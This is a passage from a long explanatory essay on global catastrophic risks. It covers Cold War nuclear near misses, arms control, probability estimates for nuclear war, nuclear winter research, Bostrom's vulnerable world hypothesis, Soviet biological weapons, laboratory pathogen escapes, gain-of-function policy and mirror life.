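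Each government's plan required the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs in return for a promise. Even if both governments preferred a world without nuclear weapons, they could have failed to reach it because neither trusted the other enough to be vulnerable for the first few years.

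Historians disagree about whether better diplomacy would have helped. Baruch's stand on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he was unlikely to let foreign inspectors move freely around a closed dictatorship. It seems doubtful that any version of the plan would have worked. The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

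### The submarine B-59, October 1962

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, four Soviet diesel submarines sailed towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The United States Navy didn't know about these torpedoes. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use them if an American attack pierced the hull.

Communication failed first. On 24 October the US Navy adopted a procedure in which its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges to tell a submarine to surface. The US government told the Soviet Foreign Ministry about the procedure, but the submarine captains later said they never received the message. They followed the crisis mainly through fragments of American public radio broadcasts. The submarines were not adapted to tropical water, so temperatures inside reached 45 to 60°C and sailors fainted.

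On 27 October American ships cornered one of the submarines, B-59, with its batteries almost flat. Witnesses disagree about what happened next. The best-known account is by Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. He says the charges the ships dropped felt like a sledgehammer striking a metal barrel. By his account, after about four hours the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who couldn't reach Moscow by radio, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that the war might already have started. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted two other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and surfaced.

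Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a different version in an interview reported by the National Security Archive (2022). In his version, the worst moment came after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over the conning tower with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky took this for an attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. He couldn't get below quickly because a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, realised that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

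Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the text of that talk, he says a plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge just before it opened fire. He says the captain could have dived by instinct, and once they were underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or past it. He doesn't mention an order to use the nuclear torpedo or his own part. His silence is weak evidence either way, because he regarded the newspaper story that revealed the incident as an attempt to defame the navy.

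National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* gives the popular version, in which three officers had to agree to a launch and Arkhipov alone refused, but says the details are controversial. Neither Orlov nor Ketov describes a vote. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), thinks the evidence for the whole episode is weak because all of it is oral history. He had hoped that files the Russian Defence Ministry declassified around 2022 would mention it. They didn't, though he accepts that the omission proves nothing. The submarine commanders' draft report from December 1962 doesn't mention it either.

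Savitsky probably called for the torpedo, since several of his crew said so. According to Peace News, a pacifist magazine, three officers who were aboard agree that he gave the order underwater, which fits Orlov's account better than Ketov's. It is much less certain how close anyone came to firing.

Kennedy and Khrushchev were both more careful than some of the people under them. Radchenko says that when Fidel Castro suggested a nuclear strike, Khrushchev was horrified and talked about it for days. Just before Kennedy announced the blockade, Khrushchev cabled his commander in Cuba and forbade him to use his short-range nuclear weapons, which the Americans knew nothing about. But a leader's caution is of limited help if a war starts before his orders arrive, or if a submarine captain with a nuclear torpedo can't receive radio messages from Moscow.

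### The false attack of November 1979

At about 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass launch of Soviet missiles. The same display appeared at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces and at the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

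NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that is still repeated, but the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls it a distortion. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators couldn't reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The underlying mistake, running such tests without a separate computer, is clearer. NORAD had asked for one, but the request failed for lack of funds.

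The alarm ended because the officers had other sources besides that one display. Satellites and radars reported directly to the command posts and showed no launches. A declassified memorandum in the National Security Archive, apparently about this alarm, says officers noticed anomalies within sixty seconds. NORAD took eight minutes to declare that it was confident no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

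The most dramatic part of the November 1979 story is also the least certain. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that William Odom, a military aide, phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report first 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say it was a false alarm. Brzezinski had let his wife sleep because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. But Odom's notes cast doubt on whether the call happened that night, and Brzezinski may have merged two alarms. According to the National Security Archive, the screens in November showed 1,400 missiles. A report of 2,200 would better fit the alarm of June 1980, when a worn-out 46-cent chip put twos in place of zeros in NORAD's messages.

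The response to the June failure also suggests how much the military had learned. NORAD launched no fighters this time, but bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Between the two false alarms, test data had entered the live system twice more, on 5 and 6 March, but staff spotted it immediately and no forces reacted, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Later that June, the Joint Chiefs ordered commanders not to move forces on a computer's warning unless the sensors confirmed it, according to a document in the National Security Archive. NORAD also finally got a separate site for testing software.

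Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that there would be more false alerts but "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer data, according to Time. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks this was complacent. He argues that complex systems routinely produce accidents, and that the outcome might have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a crisis or a real Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence was plausible. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists five occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 when senior officers had to confer about a possible attack. One was on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in training and one seemed to be heading for the United States.

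Others think writers have exaggerated the danger. A commentary in Warrior Maven, a defence website, cites a 1980 Senate investigation that found the military had never convened a Missile Attack Conference, the highest level of alarm. That is a fair reply to claims that the United States nearly launched, but it doesn't address Sagan's worry about an alarm at a more dangerous time.

### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

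The false alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a time of high tension. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, feared that the West might try to destroy his government in a surprise nuclear strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Shortly after midnight, a new Soviet satellite system signaled the launch of one American missile, then four more.

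The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flare of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, decided that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing.

Much of this rests on what Petrov said years afterwards. Meduza reports that Radchenko finds the evidence "a little bit unreliable", as with Arkhipov, and doesn't know what to make of it. Accounts differ even on what Petrov did. In Radchenko's summary he decided not to inform his superiors, while in other accounts he telephoned them to report a malfunction. His judgment removed one step on the way to a disaster, but nobody knows how many steps remained. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and Soviet commanders had their own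 reasons to wait for the radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later.

Historians have already lowered their estimate of the danger in another famous scare from that autumn, the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983, which many books say almost provoked a Soviet attack. The historian Simon Miles went back to the sources, and a reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, welcomed his article as the correction of a Cold War "myth".

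### Danger or working safeguards

People draw opposite lessons from the same incidents, and temperament doesn't always explain the difference. The yearly chance of war by false alarm is the number of alarms per year multiplied by the chance that an alarm gets past every check. Discovering another past alarm raises the estimate of the first number but lowers the estimate of the second, because no war followed.

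A long list of nuclear near misses is less frightening than it looks, because each alarm that ends harmlessly is also evidence that any one alarm is unlikely to cause a war. Suppose historians know of ten serious alarms, all harmless. The chance that such an alarm causes a war could still be one in ten, since ten in a row would then end harmlessly 35% of the time. If archives later reveal a hundred in total, all harmless, a chance of one in ten becomes almost impossible to believe (a hundred in a row would end harmlessly about 0.003% of the time), while one in a hundred remains quite plausible. Alarms would then be ten times as common and perhaps a tenth as dangerous, so the estimated risk of war would hardly change.

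This arithmetic treats all alarms alike, but it matters more whether whatever stopped an alarm would be there the next time. In 1979 the safeguard was part of the design, because the sensors had separate lines to the command posts. That is good evidence for safeguards, at least for alarms in reasonably calm periods. If Ketov is right about B-59, a calm colleague and a man standing in a stairwell with a signal lamp stopped the order. The colleague, Arkhipov, could have sailed on any of the four submarines. Petrov's case falls in between, because the Soviet system included a human judge by design, but another officer might have trusted the satellites.

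Human checks on launching nuclear weapons can also weaken over time. In the 1980s Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to missiles through a few officers in a bunker if nuclear bombs were exploding and contact with the leadership was lost. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Perimeter as a precedent for handing launch decisions to AI.

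### Arms control after New START

New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each side could also inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits.

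The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called the treaty a bad deal and wanted a new, more modern one. Within a week of the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This arrangement is not binding. Without inspectors, each side must rely on satellites and spies to know how many warheads are on the other's missiles, and both have thousands more in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that each country could roughly double its deployed strategic force by loading these stored warheads.

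China makes a successor treaty harder to negotiate. It has around 600 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia, and has been adding to them quickly. American officials don't want to agree to limits with Russia alone, while Chinese officials see no reason to accept limits until the two larger arsenals have shrunk. People working on nuclear peace and arms reduction also have fewer resources. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the field's philanthropic funding, pulled out.

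The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than its early critics expected. In 1963 Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

Crisis communication has improved as well. Radchenko thinks it uninformed to call the war in Ukraine more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans noticed Russian nuclear moves in the autumn of 2022 at once and questioned the Russian Defence Ministry about them. Russia told Washington before it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in 2024. Ord agrees that the danger was lower than in 1962, but he still thinks nuclear risk has gone up since he wrote *The Precipice*. The two views are compatible because governments have become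 better at avoiding war by misunderstanding, but have given up most of the agreements that limited what they could do to each other in a war.

### Three ways to estimate the yearly probability

The simplest method uses only the 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war, which make a rate above about 3.6% a year unlikely. For a single best guess, statisticians sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary war and one imaginary year of peace to the record:

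(0 + 1) / (81 + 2) = 1.2% a year

The estimate depends heavily on what one adds to the record. Another standard rule adds half a war and half a year of peace, which gives 0.6% a year. If the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki counts as one nuclear war in 82 years, Laplace's rule gives 2.4% a year. Survivorship bias is not a serious problem here, because most nuclear wars would leave plenty of people to record them. But the record covers very different periods, and it can't show whether the coming decades will resemble 1962 or 1995.

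Models built on near misses divide the path to war into steps. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, did this in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) for a crisis like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in about fifty years that could have set off such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and assumed that one in three actually does. For the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, he took a range from 10% to 50%, and he took the same range for the chance that this use grows into full-scale war. The two ends of his estimate are

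0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% a year

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% a year

The high end of the estimate is 25 times the low end, and the whole difference comes from two numbers that nobody can measure. The estimate also leaves out other routes to nuclear war, such as a false alarm when tensions are low.

False alarms present the same problem. GAO's five conferences in eight months amount to seven or eight a year. If alarms continued at that rate and one in 10,000 led to war, the risk would be about 0.08% a year. If one in 100 did, the risk would be 7.5% a year, and the world would have had less than a 2% chance of avoiding war in the 54 years since NORAD began to network its sensors. The absence of war is therefore strong evidence against the higher risk, but it provides little help in choosing among lower estimates.

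The third method is to ask people to estimate the risk. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 forecasters with strong records on other questions how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median forecaster said 1%. Spread evenly over about 21 years, those estimates are 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

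| Method | What it measures | Chance per year | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Any nuclear war | 1.2% | 45% |
| Hellman, high | Full-scale war after a Cuba-like crisis | 0.5% | 22% |
| Median nuclear expert | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% | 11% |
| Median skilled forecaster | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 2.4% |
| Hellman, low | Full-scale war after a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02% | 1.0% |

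The highest figure is sixty times the lowest. Part of the gap arises because the rows count different events. A single bomb used on a battlefield, for example, would count only in the first row. But much of the gap is real disagreement, and the expert and forecaster panels in the same study differed fivefold on an identical question. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, while the forecasters have a record of being right, though mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. A few tenths of a percent a year seems a reasonable middle estimate for a war that kills millions, but the figures are too uncertain to justify quoting it to two decimal places.

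### Soot, harvests and the death toll

A nuclear war that kills ten million people is well short of a global catastrophe, and whether a larger one would qualify depends mostly on how it changes the weather. Burning cities produce soot, which rain washes out within days or weeks if it stays low in the atmosphere. If the soot reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, sunlight warms it and lifts it further, and it can dim the sun for years. Since the early 1980s, scientists have called the resulting cold and darkness nuclear winter.

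Xia and colleagues published the most detailed estimates of famine after a nuclear war in *Nature Food* in 2022. They put amounts of soot from earlier studies into a climate model, then used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight to model crops and fisheries. From this they estimated how many people would be without food by the end of the second year if international food trade stopped.

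| Weapons on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows cover hypothetical wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers one between the United States and Russia. Even in the last, the explosions alone would cause fewer than half of the 800 million deaths that would count as a global catastrophe. When deaths from famine are included, a war between India and Pakistan could exceed that number.

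Critics mainly dispute the first step, the soot. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fire after a 15-kiloton explosion in detail instead of assuming that the smoke would rise. For a war with 100 such weapons, they found that only about 0.2 of 3.7 million tonnes of soot would rise above 12 kilometres, and that the effect on climate would be slight. Robock, Toon and Bardeen, whose group produced the larger estimates, objected that the simulation used a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than the middle of Karachi or Mumbai. The Los Alamos team stood by its result. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the result depends on the amount of fuel per square metre, and that dense fuel sends far more smoke high into the air.

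Evidence from real fires resolves only part of the debate about nuclear winter. When the Iraqi army set Kuwait's oil wells alight in 1991, the smoke stayed low and had little effect on the world's climate, although some proponents of nuclear winter had warned of wider harm. In 2017, smoke from Canadian forest fires did reach the stratosphere, and over two months sunlight lifted it from about 12 to 23 kilometres. Sunlight can therefore lift soot further once it is high enough. It is still unknown whether a burning modern city would send soot that high, and this can't be tested by experiment.

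Another weakness of the largest scenario is that leaders would have to choose to hit cities with 4,400 warheads. New START limited the United States and Russia to a combined 3,100 deployed strategic warheads, as the treaty counted them, and many of those would be aimed at missile silos in open country, where there is little to burn. This objection is weaker if both sides now load more warheads. The famine figures also assume that people adapt very little, though a government with a year's warning of failed harvests could slaughter livestock and eat the grain, or plant hardier crops.

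*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the latest assessment by the American National Academies, covers every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. The committee took the possibility of severe effects seriously but found large uncertainties at almost every step, above all in how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. It recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. A famine that kills more than a billion people after a large nuclear war is a serious possibility, but research has not yet established that it would happen.

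### Why extinction is unlikely

Even in the worst scenario in that table, over a billion people would still have food. Australia could still feed its population, and New Zealand has similar advantages. Both are far from most targets, are surrounded by sea that moderates the cold, and normally grow much more food than they eat. The soot would also fall out of the stratosphere over roughly a decade. Extinction would require every group of survivors to die out, including those with farms, fisheries, libraries and a functioning government.

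Fallout is less of a threat to human survival than it is in films. As a rule of thumb, its radiation drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the dose rate is 1,000 units one hour after the explosion, it falls to about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. Fallout would kill a great many people downwind who had no shelter, but present arsenals couldn't spread a lethal dose over the whole planet.

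This is why Ord and most other specialists consider extinction one of the less likely outcomes, at least with arsenals of the present size. But the models may leave something out, just as everyone overlooked nuclear winter for the first 37 years of the nuclear age. A nuclear war is more likely to cause permanent loss through its aftermath, depending on whether the survivors recover and what sort of governments they live under.

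## Engineered pathogens

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because the uranium or plutonium for a bomb is very hard to produce. Biology has no equivalent bottleneck. A pathogen, or disease-causing germ, makes copies of itself, and doctors and drug companies already use many of the skills needed to work with one. With or without advanced AI, the means of mass killing could spread from a few governments to thousands of laboratories, which could make the world more dangerous even if nobody's intentions got worse.

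### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to draw.

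Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose it had turned out that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the students would have tried to guess the reason. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries after losing a few cities, using informants and police raids. In his pessimistic scenario, societies fall into nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can put a bomb together.

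Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features: states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

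| Bostrom's type | What goes wrong | His example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people choose it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | A great many people each do slight damage for private gain | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, and it has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

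Types 2a and 2b are coordination failures, and type 0 is a shared false belief. Bostrom uses the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to show how easily experts can make such a mistake. American scientists predicted that the bomb would release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. During the Second World War, scientists on the American bomb project had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and it was lucky that they got that calculation right.

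Pathogens are the most plausible route to a type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build a weapon in a year. If the weapon is a bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few more years, because a single group would need to succeed only once.

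The risk from engineered pathogens depends heavily on how many people have access to them. Suppose one person in a million would release one in any given year if they could. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them does so is 0.1% a year. The chance rises to 3% with 30,000 people and 63% with a million.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups can do more damage than they used to, whether with germs, bombs or computers. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He also worries that policies made for extreme and unlikely cases tend to be bad.

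Bioterrorism has killed few people so far. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had murderous intentions, a great deal of money and several trained scientists, but it lacked the skill to carry out a biological attack. It tried repeatedly to spread disease in the early 1990s and apparently made nobody ill, then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. The sender probably had the skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. But the tools have changed since then. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later. Past attacks also give little warning of a technology that nobody has used yet.

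### Bostrom's remedies and their dangers

Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects a general halt to technology because it would require ending inventive work almost everywhere, and he would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He favours differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

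Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. Civilisation might survive thousands of attackers or might not survive one. Suppose the number it could survive is equally likely to fall anywhere across four powers of ten. Halving the attackers shifts their number by 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 7.5% of that range.

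The remaining options are policing within states and stronger international government. For policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so he considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

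Global surveillance is itself dangerous, and Bostrom lists many of the reasons. A despot could use it to prevent any rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to make everyone live the same way. If a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because no other country would be left to show that something better was possible. Bostrom takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

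The risk of abuse also accumulates. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone uses the system to impose tyranny, the chance over a century is 39%. The system would also have to be extraordinarily accurate. If one person in a million is a plotter, there are about 8,000 in the world. Software that wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter.

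Much narrower measures would carry little of this danger because they don't require the apparatus of a police state. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and a rule that laboratories order synthetic DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of buying their own machines to make it. These measures wouldn't stop every possible black ball.

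### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union watched its citizens more closely than most states of its time, and it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States renounced such weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them, came into force in 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its three depositary governments. At about the same time, Soviet leaders expanded their programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet military kept the smallpox virus for use as a weapon, even though the country had proposed the campaign that eradicated the disease and donated huge amounts of vaccine to it.

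The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Governments accepted this partly because many officers thought that biological weapons had little military use and that a country that cheated would therefore gain little. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

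In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted over its southern edge, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and the KGB seized hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid their notes and tissue samples. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. That year the American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the meat story plausible, led a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

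Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so the outbreak ended on its own. If the plant had released a contagious disease, thirteen years of official lies would have done far more harm.

The Soviet case shows that a treaty can fail completely without anyone noticing. It is weaker evidence about how governments behave in general, since most countries seem never to have wanted biological weapons, and no state has used them on a large scale since Japan did so in China during the Second World War. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said inspections would expose commercial secrets and still fail to catch cheats. Their objection was reasonable, since the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, but governments have not agreed on a better system.

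### How often pathogens escape

Sverdlovsk was one of several such accidents. In 1977 a strain of influenza reappeared after about twenty years and spread around the world, almost unchanged from its form around 1950. It probably came from a laboratory freezer, perhaps through a vaccine trial that went wrong, and one common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox and became the last person to die of it. The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic, and in Beijing it spread to other people and killed one. In 2019 a leak from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, a disease of livestock.

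In *The Lancet Microbe*, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues counted the published cases of laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes. The true numbers are certainly higher, because many countries don't require laboratories to report accidents and few laboratories want to publicise them. But most of the 309 people didn't infect anyone else.

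For pandemics, what matters is how often a laboratory infects someone with a disease that then spreads out of control. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated this in 2014 for experiments that make influenza easier to transmit. American records suggested about a 0.2% chance of an infection for each year that a high-security laboratory operates. They put the chance that one such infection starts a pandemic at between 5% and 60%:

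0.2% × 5% = 0.01% per laboratory per year

0.2% × 60% = 0.12% per laboratory per year

Ten laboratories that did this work for ten years would then have between a 1% and an 11% chance of starting a pandemic.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did some of the experiments, replied that the precautions at his own laboratory made such an accident far less likely. He calculated that it would happen less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Lipsitch and Inglesby may well have been too pessimistic about the best laboratories, since their figures came from ordinary ones. But Fouchier's number isn't a believable estimate of the risk, because the chance that he had overlooked something, as the Castle Bravo scientists did, is vastly greater than one in 33 billion.

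The U.S. government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments in 2014 and allowed funding again in 2017 with extra review. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* banned federal money for seven kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function research", such as work that makes a pathogen more transmissible. An independent body must review any research that might come close to the banned kinds. Scientists who fail to report such work can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

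Even some scientists who wanted stricter rules dislike this version. Lipsitch said it could be too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article adds that about half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other experts fear the policy will leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks. A rule that prevents a laboratory accident could still do more harm than good if it also stops a vaccine from being developed.

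### What Covid-19 showed about collective response

Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from an infected animal or a laboratory. If it came from a laboratory, estimates of how often accidents cause pandemics should go up. But the origin doesn't change what governments did once the virus was spreading.

Governments were often slow to share bad news about COVID-19, and they often had reasons to be. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in early January 2020 for warning his colleagues. After Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, vaccine makers began work within days. In November 2021, when South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, other countries banned flights from southern Africa. Those bans give the next government that finds a new variant a reason to delay reporting it.

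Governments also shared vaccines badly. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that vaccines prevented about 14 million Covid deaths in their first year of use, or nearly 20 million including deaths missing from official records. Rich countries had bought far more doses than they needed, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received one. This was a common kind of coordination failure, in which each government protected its own voters first although every country was at risk from new variants that arose abroad.

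Some governments handled the pandemic very well. New Zealand closed its border, eliminated the virus for long periods and had few or no excess deaths over the pandemic's first three years. It had the advantage of being a remote island country, but Britain is also an island and did much worse.

The world would not necessarily fail more badly against a deadlier disease than it did against Covid. Covid killed well under 1% of the people it infected, most of those who died were old, and much of the resistance to restrictions came from people who judged, often correctly, that their own risk was low. Few people would insist on going to a restaurant if a disease killed a third of those who caught it. But greater caution would not make up for a lack of stockpiled protective equipment, and nurses and lorry drivers might refuse to work without it.

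Preparation since the Covid pandemic has been uneven. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the hardest question, how to share samples of pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. The United States didn't take part, and that August its government cancelled 22 projects to develop vaccines based on mRNA, the technology behind two of the Covid vaccines developed fastest.

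### A warning about mirror life

Scientists have tried to stop one dangerous technology before it exists. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) warned against creating bacteria built from mirror images of the usual molecules of life. Some of the 38 scientists who signed it had spent years working towards the technology, according to Think Global Health. The signatories thought it could be possible within 10 to 30 years.

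Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that people can taste left-handed glucose but can't digest it, because their enzymes don't fit it. Immune systems also depend on the shapes of molecules, as do the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria. A mirror bacterium, built from the opposite forms, might therefore infect people, animals and plants without setting off their usual defences, and it might spread through soil and water with few natural enemies.

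Nobody can test how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be without making one, so the danger remains an inference. It would find fewer nutrients it could use, as The Straits Times notes. Its reversed molecules might also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to British science advisers cited in kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The case against creating one is still strong, because the main hoped-for benefits, such as drugs that last longer in the body, require only mirror molecules, not a living mirror cell.

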